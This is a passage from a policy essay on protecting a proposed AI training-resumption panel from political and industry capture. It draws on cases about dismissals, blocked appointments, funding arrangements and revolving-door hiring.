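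Bustani appealed to the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. In Judgment 2232, issued in July 2003, the tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful because letting governments end such an appointment at will would leave international officials vulnerable to pressure and political change. It awarded him his lost pay for the rest of the term and €50,000 in moral damages. The OPCW paid, but Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina had already been running it for a year and stayed in the post, so the governments that had sought Bustani's removal still got the result they wanted. An award of that size would not deter a state with billions of dollars at stake in a resumption decision. The MIRI draft would make a similar removal easier to defend, because its recall clause grants the power of removal in advance and lists no grounds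 for using it.

A member who is refused a second term has even less to challenge in court. In the same week of April 2002, governments met in Geneva to choose a chair for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for them. Robert Watson, the chair since 1997, wanted to continue. In February 2001, a few weeks after President George W. Bush took office, an ExxonMobil lobbyist had asked the White House in a memo, "Can Watson be replaced now at the request of the U.S.?" The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, obtained the memo under freedom of information law and published it shortly before the IPCC vote. The Bush administration backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, who beat Watson by 76 votes to 49.

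The memo shows that an interested company wanted Watson out and told the government so. It does not show that the company caused his replacement, because many developing countries had their own reasons to want a chair from the developing world. The case for capture also fails Carpenter and Moss's standard because that standard requires a shift in policy. In 2001, under Watson, the IPCC put the probability that human emissions had caused most of the recent warming above 66%. In 2007, under Pachauri, it put that probability above 90% and called the warming of the climate "unequivocal".

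The most likely explanation is that ExxonMobil had little to gain from controlling the chair (a small R in Laffont and Tirole's model). Hundreds of scientists write the IPCC's assessments and governments approve the summaries line by line, so a chair cannot quietly reverse a finding. A Director-General who alone may propose a new ceiling would be far more valuable to capture, so spreading that power over a panel would protect the rulings even if somebody captured the chair.

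### Seats that nobody fills

Where appointments need everyone's agreement, one government can shut down a body by withholding its own. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) was in effect the highest court for trade disputes. It had seven members with four-year terms, renewable once, and three of them heard each appeal. Every WTO government had to accept each appointment. In 2016 the Obama administration blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea and openly cited rulings he had taken part in. Former members protested that this would put pressure on everyone still serving.

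From 2017 the Trump administration refused to let any selection begin, and the remaining members' terms ran out. On 10 December 2019 the membership fell from three to one, too few to hear a new appeal. The last member's term ended in November 2020. The Biden administration maintained the block, and by early 2025 the United States had turned down, more than eighty times, a proposal by 130 governments to fill the seats.

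A government that loses a World Trade Organization case can now block the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after losing to the European Union over its ban on nickel ore exports. The EU and some other WTO members have set up a substitute arbitration arrangement, but it binds only those that join.

The default determines whether a boycott of this kind would prolong a training halt or end it. If training stays forbidden until the panel approves it, a state that wants a longer halt can keep the panel short of members. If the halt lapses unless the panel renews it, a state that wants an early restart can do the same. In either case, the state would not have to make a technical argument.

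The American complaint had some basis, however. Successive administrations said that the Appellate Body had invented obligations that no government had accepted, treated its own rulings as binding precedent and missed its deadlines. Some other governments shared parts of this view. WTO members could overturn an appeal ruling only by consensus, which required the winner's agreement, so a government that thought the judges had erred had almost no lawful remedy except its power to block appointments.

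### A whole committee at once

The dismissals at the US vaccine committee were faster and went further. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends which vaccines Americans should receive and when. The director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may adopt, change or reject its advice, but insurers must cover the vaccines it recommends. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members and days later named eight successors, many with a record of opposing vaccines, according to BioSpace's *ACIP skips votes on COVID and Moderna’s mRESVIA*.

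Kennedy justified this as a remedy for capture. He wrote that the committee suffered from "persistent conflicts of interest" and had become "little more than a rubber stamp for any vaccine", as quoted in BioSpace's *ACIP meeting delayed indefinitely*. He did not have to prove this before he acted. A government that wanted to pack a resumption panel could say the same about any member who had once worked for a developer or taken a grant from one, as many AI specialists have.

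The recommendations soon changed. At its first meeting, the new committee voted against further use of flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, but reaffirmed annual flu vaccination for nearly everyone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026*. Later votes downgraded the recommendations for COVID-19 shots and for giving newborns the hepatitis B vaccine. Kennedy's appointees did not always vote together. In September 2025, a proposal to require a prescription for COVID-19 shots ended in a 6–6 tie, and Martin Kulldorff, whom Kennedy had made chair, cast the deciding vote against it, according to PBS's *How RFK Jr.’s hand-picked CDC advisory panel voted on COVID vaccines*.

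The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. Their strongest claim was under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires such committees to be "fairly balanced" in the views represented and the work to be done. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy found that Kennedy had probably broken the Act, in an order that the government's lawyers later attached to their appeal papers (Woodward and Zorn (2026), in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*). Murphy examined each member and wrote that, even on the most generous reading, only six of the fifteen then serving had meaningful experience with vaccines. The others included a psychiatrist, an emergency physician and a transplant surgeon, whose expertise in their own fields he did not question.

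Murphy also compared Kennedy's selection process with the usual one, which had traditionally taken about two years. The CDC asked thirty partner organisations and many academic centres for candidates, collected letters of recommendation and declarations of interests, and had a steering committee review the applicants. Kennedy's search had taken less than four months, and he had announced the first new names only two days after the dismissals. Murphy treated this haste as evidence in itself. Judges who would hesitate to rule on who counts as an expert can still check whether a minister followed a published procedure, which is a good reason to publish one.

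Murphy suspended 13 of the 15 appointments, along with the new committee's votes. He also suspended a CDC decision of 5 January 2026 that had cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations. The CDC had made that decision on the advice of three officials from other health agencies, without consulting the committee. Even perfect protection for a panel's members would achieve little if the government could make decisions without consulting them.

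Murphy's order left the committee without a quorum and did not bring back the 17 people whom Kennedy had dismissed. Reuters' *COVID shots, newer vaccines in limbo* (2026) reported that by April newly approved vaccines lacked official guidance and it was unclear whether insurers would pay for some of them. Woodward and Zorn argued that Murphy should have suspended only enough appointments to restore the balance, or none, and that his approach invited judges to vet advisers across the government. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported in *State of U.S. Vaccine Policy* (2026) that a revised charter in May still gave Kennedy the final say over membership and did not specify how often the committee must meet.

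A federal appeals court heard the case on 6 October 2026. The government had appealed only against the suspension of the appointments, not the suspension of the votes or of the January decision (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). Chief Judge David Barron said it was "hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address". The committee had not met since Murphy's ruling and had cancelled two meetings.

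Both sides in this dispute say they want a working committee, but in a dispute over a resumption panel, one side might not want the panel to work. A government that hoped to prolong the halt could dismiss the members, appoint plainly unqualified successors, and let a court suspend them. The government would lose the case, but the panel couldn't approve anything.

### Protection against dismissal

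The usual defence against political dismissal is for-cause removal, a rule that members can be dismissed only for reasons listed in law. American law has largely withdrawn this protection. In March 2025, according to the ABA Journal, President Trump dismissed the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without giving a cause. The FTC's statute allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court precedent. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

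Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The Constitution gives the executive power to the president, so he must be able to remove those who use it. An agency uses it when it writes binding rules for private parties, judges cases against them or sues them. An American agency that decided which developers could train would almost certainly do the first of these, so Congress probably could not protect its members from the president. The ruling does not reach the employees of an international organisation. But the American inspector who must sign off on each run under the MIRI draft would presumably be a US official, and a president who wanted a run to start or stop could probably replace an inspector who disagreed. (The Court left open how far its ruling applies to lower-ranking officials.)

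On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld for-cause protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack. The case also shows how a president can try to remove an official under a for-cause rule. Trump wrote to Governor Lisa Cook that she might have made false statements on mortgage agreements, and declared her removed. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence* recounts that she sued and that a district court's injunction kept her in her post while the case went on. Under a for-cause rule, a hostile government has a reason to search members' records for grounds to dismiss them, and most people with long careers have signed a document carelessly.

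The European Central Bank (ECB) has stronger protection, because the EU treaties and the bank's statute separate the power to appoint from the power to dismiss. EU leaders appoint the six members of its Executive Board to non-renewable eight-year terms but cannot dismiss them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can force a member to retire, and only at the request of the bank's own governing bodies. The member must have committed serious misconduct or no longer meet the conditions for the job. The governors of the national central banks, who also vote on interest rates, have terms of at least five years. Their governments may dismiss them only on the same grounds, and the dismissed governor or the ECB can challenge the decision before the Court.

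Latvia tested these rules in February 2018, when its anti-corruption bureau arrested the governor of the central bank, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, on suspicion of taking a bribe, which he denied. The bureau released him but barred him from carrying out his duties. Latvia argued that this was not a dismissal because he was still governor. The Court of Justice disagreed in its judgment of 26 February 2019, reasoning that a government could otherwise get round the protection by imposing one temporary ban after another. The court asked Latvia for enough evidence to indicate serious misconduct. Latvia supplied none, so the court annulled the ban, without ruling on whether he was guilty. Rimšēvičs went back to work while the criminal case against him continued.

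He had been out for a year. Courts took about as long in the other cases:

| Who lost the post | When | Court ruling | Months | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| José Bustani, OPCW | April 2002 | July 2003 | 15 | Compensation; successor stayed |
| Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, Bank of Latvia | February 2018 | February 2019 | 12 | Returned to office |
| Rebecca Slaughter, FTC | March 2025 | June 2026 | 15 | Dismissal upheld |
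| US vaccine committee | June 2025 | March 2026 | 9 | Most successors suspended; no quorum |

A developer can complete a training run in less time than any of these courts took to rule. If a government can remove a member and win the vote the next day, a judgment in her favour the following year comes too late to stop the run. Cook's case suggests a better rule, under which a member keeps her seat until the court has ruled.

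### Terms on paper and terms in practice

Economists have also studied whether such rules work, most closely at central banks. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992), scored the central bank laws of 72 countries on matters such as the governor's term and the grounds for dismissal. In industrial countries, greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation. In developing countries, inflation was not visibly related to legal independence, but it was related to how often governors actually changed. Argentina replaced its governor almost once a year on average, regardless of the term set by law.

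Frequent turnover of central bank governors could be a result of inflation as well as a cause. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan later studied governors in well over a hundred countries and found that high inflation made an early exit more likely, as did elections and political instability. Guillermo Vuletin and Ling Zhu then separated early removals by who replaced the governor, and found that the link with inflation came mainly from cases in which a government ally took over. An early departure alone is therefore poor evidence of political control, and anyone monitoring a resumption panel should also look at the successor.

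There are many of these studies, but they offer only limited support for tenure rules. Countries that obey their central bank laws tend to have independent courts and a free press, which may account for much of the benefit attributed to tenure rules. Inflation figures also come out every month, so a government that installs a pliant governor soon faces public consequences. An expert body on AI training would lack this check because nobody would publish a monthly measure of how dangerous the next training run is.

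Of the separate safeguards, the ban on second terms has the clearest logic, because a member who cannot be reappointed has one less reason to please whoever makes the appointments. Erik Voeten found some evidence for this in *The Impartiality of International Judges*, his 2008 study of dissents at the European Court of Human Rights. Judges with insecure careers were somewhat more likely to side with their own government when it was a party to the case. Judges' personal views on human rights explained more of their votes, and rules about terms would not change those views. In 2010 the court replaced its renewable six-year terms with single nine-year terms. The weakness of a single term is that the member will need another job afterwards, and a developer may be able to offer one.

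Staggered terms slow down a government that wants to fill the panel with allies. If a panel has fifteen members who serve nine-year terms, with five seats falling vacant every three years, even a government that controlled every appointment would need two rounds to get a majority, which would take between three and six years. But this works only if nobody can dismiss members early. Kennedy dismissed every member of the American vaccine committee in one day, although their terms were staggered.

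### Nomination, deadlock and correction

Splitting the choice of members between several institutions makes it harder for any one of them to pack the panel. The United Nations did this for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 to summarise research on AI's risks and benefits. The Secretary-General selects forty candidates after an open call, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

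The Assembly was able to appoint forty scientists over the objection of the United States, the leading AI power, partly because the panel has no authority over anyone and the United States loses nothing by ignoring it. A resumption panel appointed this way would be hard for any single state to pack, but the United States would be unlikely to obey it. Scher and colleagues' draft has the opposite problem. The two states that matter most would accept the body because they would control it.

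A compromise would be to let the great powers reject candidates but not choose them. American employers and unions often select labour arbitrators this way, taking turns to strike names from a list. For a panel of fifteen, scientific academies could propose twenty-five people, and the United States and China could each strike five, leaving at least fifteen. A government that refused to take part would only forfeit its strikes, so it could not leave the panel empty as the United States did with the WTO's Appellate Body. Much would then depend on who chose the academies, and both governments would try to influence that.

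A simpler remedy for vacancies is to let members stay on until they are replaced, as judges of the International Court of Justice do. That keeps a quorum, but it gives any government that likes the current members a reason to block their successors, and a nine-year term could become indefinite. A better remedy is in the UN trade law commission's arbitration rules, under which an outside authority can appoint a side's arbitrator if that side fails to do so within thirty days.

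These protections make bad members as hard to remove as good ones. A court can recognise misconduct, but members of a resumption panel are more likely to fail in other ways. A member may have stopped following the research years ago, or decided that no evidence could ever justify a restart, or that every delay is foolish. Under the ECB's rules she would keep her seat in each case, and a panel with several such members could give poor rulings for most of a decade. The WTO dispute suggests that governments may block appointments when they believe a body has gone wrong and the rules offer them no remedy.

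Letting governments correct the panel's rulings is safer than letting them dismiss its members. If governments think the panel is too strict or too lax, they can publicly rewrite the conditions for resuming training and take responsibility for the change. Terms of six years instead of nine would bring in members with more current knowledge but make the panel somewhat less independent. If a member has taken bribes, the panel could ask a court to remove her, as the ECB's governing bodies can. The accused member would keep her seat while the court deliberated, but any approval that depended on her vote would wait. This rule might delay training unnecessarily, but that mistake is easier to undo than a wrongful approval. Only the panel could bring such a case, so a government or developer that wanted to hold up a rival would first have to persuade the member's colleagues.

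## Who pays for the body

Even if nobody can dismiss the panel's members, they still need testers, secure offices and a great deal of computing time, and the people who pay for these can put pressure on the panel without changing its membership. A developer that pays for its own examination will usually get to choose the examiner. A government can stop paying, or fund only the work it likes. If the money comes from a fee on each application, the applicants will want quick answers in return.

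American politicians and companies argued in 2026 about who should pay for an expert body, but the body they had in mind would test models before release, not decide when training may resume.

### A regulator on the industry's budget

Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body in a July essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He expected most of its money to come from the industry, since it would have to attract leading engineers and buy enough computing power for large-scale tests. Developers would show the body their models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of entering the American market. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the developers, which would make it similar to a resumption panel.

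His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The brokers fund it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Within days, according to Lawfare, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a similar AI regulator. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block model releases from its first day.

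Industry funding has a practical advantage because AI engineers are expensive and legislatures often underfund regulators. Another Lawfare article argues in favor of the FINRA model that financial regulators have used and refined it for nearly a century. But its record is mixed. Congress gave the SEC more power over the self-regulators in 1975, after gaps in their work had become clear, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

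A worse failure came to light in 1994. Two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at the customers' expense. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, owned the Nasdaq market and was also supposed to police it. In 1996 the SEC found that it had investigated too little and that Nasdaq dealers had exercised undue influence over its regulatory work. The SEC ordered 14 changes, one of which brought more outsiders into its governance. (The dealers had several kinds of influence, so the case does not show how much their money mattered.)

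In November 2026 FINRA asked to end the public majority on its board. The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* lists the request as SR-FINRA-2026-024, with comments due by 4 December. According to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), the board would shrink from 16–25 seats to 13–20, and industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two. The smallest board would have seven industry governors, five public governors and the chief executive. The audit committee would keep its public majority.

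FINRA has a reasonable case, noting that professional staff control enforcement decisions, that the SEC would still supervise it, and that its predecessor gave up Nasdaq in 2006, which removed the particular conflict behind the 1996 order. But the public majority always depended on the SEC's willingness to insist on it, which was hard to sustain for thirty years after the odd-eighths scandal. An AI body with the same structure could start with a public majority and lose it the same way, through a filing that few people outside the industry read.

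Industry may still control a board that has a public majority. PIABA's *FINRA Governance Review*, from an association of lawyers who represent investors, counted 13 public governors and 10 from industry, but argued that public governors with sympathies or ties to the industry could leave it in control. FINRA has also shown signs of leniency. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that FINRA placed no firm in its "restricted" category in the first year it could, although a consultancy had counted at least 13 candidates. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, accepts a narrow role for self-regulators but argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader …* (2026) that they cannot replace public oversight.

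The most detailed answer to Hassabis came nine days after his essay, from three specialists writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, proposes separating three functions and funding them differently. Only money from outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Developers would pay for testing tools that every evaluator could use. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations. Developers would also sign multiyear agreements that tied their funding to access to their models, including unreleased ones, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

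This arrangement uses the most independent funding to define "safe", where bias would do the most damage. A lenient definition would affect every later ruling, while a single lenient test affects one. The division is incomplete, though, because whoever builds the testing tools also influences what evaluators can measure cheaply. If the shared tools detected help with cyberattacks well but deception poorly, the panel would learn much more about cyberattacks than about deception.

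### Paying for one's own examination

On 18 September 2026, before signing the September accord, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's staff would work inside Anthropic to attack its newest models, assess whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic would fund the work directly. Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, but that neither existed yet.

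Accenture was also a large customer, with the biggest deployment of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, so it had two reasons to stay on good terms with the company it was examining. No standards yet specified what an embedded evaluator was allowed to see or required to report.

Accenture's evaluators could have careers that depend on Anthropic, even though the contract would bring in only a small share of the firm's revenue. Spread evenly, Anthropic's $1 billion would come to $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. The auditor Arthur Andersen was hardly more dependent on the energy company Enron, which paid it $52 million in 2000, well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. Andersen still approved Enron accounts that turned out to be grossly misleading. The partners who dealt with Enron had much more to lose than the firm did, because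 their careers depended on that client.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's article is one of many to compare company-funded evaluators with credit-rating agencies, which companies pay to grade their debt.

Those agencies gave high grades to mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. An earlier episode is a cleaner test of whether it matters who pays.

Investors once paid the American rating agencies. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974, so for about four years issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie used this gap in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). They studied bonds that both agencies rated in the 1970s, with Moody's grade for each bond as the benchmark.

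While investors paid S&P, its grades were lower than Moody's on average. Once S&P began charging issuers, its grades rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was confined to bonds likely to bring in large fees, where S&P had the most to gain by pleasing the issuer, and bonds of weaker credit quality, where the issuer had the most to gain from a better grade. A general loosening of S&P's standards in 1974 would not easily explain that pattern.

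The study does not establish that the higher ratings were wrong. Samuel Bonsall examined the same change in a 2014 paper and found that ratings became more informative about issuers' later performance, perhaps because companies told an agency more once they were its clients. Developers might likewise be more open with an evaluator they had hired. A panel with a legal right to the information could get that benefit without the conflict of interest.

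The best evidence on how to break the link comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Large polluters there had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee, which was often too low to cover proper measurements. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013).

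The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements soon afterwards. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems and were more truthful about the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come from better auditors. Plants under the new system also cut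 their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the fixed fee or the repeat measurements. A panel that copied only the cheapest part might see very little improvement. Repeat measurements would also be harder for AI. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but two teams that look for deception in a model may use different methods and honestly disagree. The panel could at least have a second team rerun the first team's tests from its records, which would expose invented or selectively reported results but not a badly chosen test.

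### Fees and deadlines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is partly funded by the companies it regulates, but they don't choose who examines their applications. Until 1992, taxpayers funded its reviews of new drugs, and companies and patients complained of long delays. Congress then let the agency charge companies for each application, and in return the FDA promised to meet targets for review times. A company that submitted a new drug with clinical data in fiscal year 2025 paid about $4.3 million. In recent years such fees have covered about two thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs.

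The fee does not depend on whether the FDA approves the drug, so companies cannot use it to buy approval. They gain influence when the fees come up for renewal. The law that permits the fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates the next set of targets with the industry. An agency that depended on fees for most of its reviewers' salaries would be reluctant to disappoint the industry in those talks.

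Reviews did become faster. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The FDA now usually aims to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Daniel Carpenter and several colleagues, found that FDA drug approvals bunched just before the review deadlines. Drugs approved in those last weeks later had more safety problems, including market withdrawals and severe warnings, than drugs approved at other times. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the deadlines had cut short the final stage of deliberation. FDA officials disputed an earlier version of the safety finding in 2008. Difficult drugs may also take longer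 to review and be riskier anyway, which would explain part of the pattern even if the deadlines didn't rush reviewers.

Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in a 2008 cost-benefit analysis that quicker access to drugs under the fee system had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA later withdrew had caused the loss of at most 56,000. On these figures, the fee system was worth having even if Carpenter was right about the deadlines.

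That conclusion may not apply to frontier models, because it depends on regulators being able to limit the harm from a mistaken approval. When the FDA withdraws a harmful drug, patients who have not yet taken it are safe. A panel could not reliably undo a dangerous restart, so it should be much less willing to trade accuracy for speed. It would still need a timetable, because members who feared blame could otherwise delay an application for years. If the panel missed a deadline, it could be required to publish its reasons and name the missing evidence, while training stayed forbidden. Above all, applicants should not negotiate the deadlines with an agency whose next budget they are about to approve.

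### Earmarks and departures

States rarely pay a fee for each application. They fund international organisations through regular dues or voluntary gifts, which donors often earmark for a stated purpose. The World Health Organization (WHO) gets less than a fifth of its budget from dues. Most of the rest comes from earmarked gifts, including those from the Gates Foundation, which has given more for polio eradication than for anything else.

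Earmarked funding can skew an expert body's work without corrupting anyone. The money for polio has done a great deal of good, but the organisation's governing assembly may vote for one set of priorities while its donors fund another, and staff learn to propose work that donors will pay for. On a resumption panel, a developer-friendly government might pay only for studies of medical models. Even if all of those studies were honest, the panel would know much more about the benefits of a restart than about its dangers. A government that wanted a long halt could produce the opposite imbalance by paying only for research on catastrophes.

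The United States, WHO's largest donor, had provided about $1.3 billion in 2022 and 2023. On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered it to leave, citing among other things the organisation's handling of COVID-19 and the size of American payments. The departure took effect a year later, with about $260 million in dues unpaid. WHO had meanwhile cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%, to $4.2 billion, and in November 2025 it expected to lose nearly a quarter of its posts by the middle of 2026. The remaining members agreed to raise their dues by 20%, which replaced only part of the loss. (Other donors were cutting their aid at the same time, so the American exit does not account for all of it.)

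When a funder leaves a small expert body, the body's central work can shrink by much more than the funder's share of the budget. Suppose a body has a budget of $500 million a year. Its largest funder, a government, gives $150 million without conditions. The other funders give $350 million, of which they have earmarked $150 million for research projects. Security, offices and permanent staff cost $180 million, whatever the workload. The remaining $170 million pays for examining ten applications from developers, at $17 million each. If the government left, the body would have $20 million for this work, enough to examine one application.

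| $ million a year | Everyone pays | Largest payer (30%) leaves | Largest payer leaves, but no share exceeded 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 500 | 350 | 450 |
| Earmarked research | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Fixed costs | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Left for examinations | 170 | 20 | 120 |
| Applications examined | 10 | 1 | 7 |

If the payer leaves, the panel loses 30% of its income but 90% of its examinations, because it cannot redirect earmarked money or reduce security costs in proportion. Even a remark from the payer about next year's contribution might be enough to make a chair reconsider a difficult ruling.

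As with empty seats, the default determines whether such a collapse prolongs the halt or ends it.

### Money without a master

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy want neutral funding for the specifications but do not say who should provide it. Charitable donors could supply some of it, though they may bring their own convictions. Governments could fund a larger and more permanent budget through a mandatory levy set by a formula.

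If developers paid for each approved training run, the panel would earn nothing until it ended the halt. A levy on sales of existing models would bring in money during the halt, but the panel's income would rise with the success of the industry it supervises. It would be better to fix the panel's total budget first, then divide the bill among developers by their sales or the number of advanced chips they own, so that no ruling would change the panel's income.

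The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it licenses, but Congress sets the total. The companies cannot punish the commission by withholding a payment, so they lobby Congress over the rates, which is slower and more public than quietly threatening the regulator. In 2024, Congress lowered the charges for applicants with advanced reactor designs.

An endowment would remove the annual bill. At a yearly return of 4% after inflation, a budget of $500 million would require $12.5 billion, a little over 0.5% of Anthropic's expected valuation. The founders would have to pay it in before the panel's first ruling, when they did not yet know whom it would disappoint. The trustees would need to avoid AI shares, and arguably broad stock-market funds too, because a decision to let training resume could raise the value of the panel's own endowment.

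The cost of examinations may grow faster than an endowment's returns. If the cost of each examination rose 20% a year, a fixed budget would pay for only half as many after about four years, and the panel would have to ask somebody for more money. A fully endowed panel would also be hard to discipline if it performed badly. Governments that had given up control over both its members and its money could still rewrite the conditions for resuming training, but they could not make a lazy panel do its job.

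Whether its money comes from a levy or an endowment, the panel still needs a way to choose who examines each developer. It could pay evaluators from a pooled fund and assign them at random, as in Gujarat, where the regulator adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. This method is harder to introduce where the companies are more powerful. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign rating agencies to complex securities, so that issuers could no longer choose them. The final law only required a study of the idea, and the SEC never set up the board.

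A lottery also needs several competent evaluators, and few organisations can test a frontier model. If there are four and one is too lenient, a developer that may reapply after each refusal, with a new draw every time, has a 58% chance of drawing the lenient one within three attempts. The panel can prevent this by sending a repeat application back to the evaluator that refused the first. It could also draw two evaluators and require both to pass the model, so that one lenient evaluator would not be enough.

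A cap on any one payer's share limits the damage from a departure, as the last column of the table shows. If the formula spread the missing money over the remaining payers, losing one with a 30% share would raise their bills by 43%, while under a 10% cap the rise would be at most 11%. The United Nations caps any member's share of its regular budget at 22%, the rate at which the United States is assessed. Olof Palme, the Swedish prime minister, suggested a much lower cap in 1985 so that the organisation would depend less on a single member.

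If no payer could supply more than 10% of a resumption panel's budget, the panel would need at least ten payers, and there may not be ten frontier developers. In that case governments would have to contribute too, including many with little AI industry. The US and Chinese governments might welcome the smaller bill but would probably resent having no more financial influence than Brazil. The cap also has to count related payers as one. Otherwise, three companies that depend on the same investor could supply 30% of the budget and withdraw it together, and a developer and the government that protects it could do the same with 20%.

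These remedies work best together, since each has a weakness that another covers. A levy with capped shares protects the body's total funding, and the lottery stops a developer from using its share to pick a friendly examiner. A reserve of one year's spending would give the other payers time to adjust if one left. In the invented budget, $150 million of savings would cover the missing contribution for a year, about as long as the courts took to rule on the dismissals of Bustani and Rimšēvičs.

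Even funding set by a legal formula may fail if the head of the body does not want the money. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its funds from the Federal Reserve, under a law meant to spare it yearly budget fights in Congress. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, whom President Trump had just installed, told the Federal Reserve that he needed nothing for the next quarter. That July, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could request by almost half. A panel's founders could guard against a refusal like Vought's by having the levy arrive automatically, whether or not the panel's head asked for it. To keep any single legislature from cutting the budget, they would have to write it into the international agreement.

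## Jobs, shares and social ties between the body and developers

Even a well-funded panel has to hire people who understand frontier training, and most of them learned about it at a developer. Some will want to work for a developer again and may do it favours. Others will still have close friends at the company, or own shares or options whose value depends on the ruling. Members may also feel loyal to a company they have left, or have spent so long among developers' staff that they share the staff's view of the risks. A remedy for one of these problems often doesn't address the others. For instance, a ban on industry jobs after service doesn't affect shares that a member already owns.

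### The next employer

Economists have studied whether the prospect of a future job influences officials' decisions, with conflicting results. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann followed American patent examiners, some of whom leave for law firms that file patent applications. Across roughly a million decisions, the examiners who moved had approved their future employers' applications 10 to 20% more often than would otherwise be expected. They were also more lenient toward other firms that might have hired them, and most lenient in years when firms were recruiting. Later inventors cited these patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker ones.

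Credit analysts sometimes leave rating agencies for companies they have rated. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before leaving, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings by a fraction of a notch on average (a notch is one step on the scale, such as from A to A+). They did not inflate the ratings of the other companies they covered, so general leniency does not explain the inflation.

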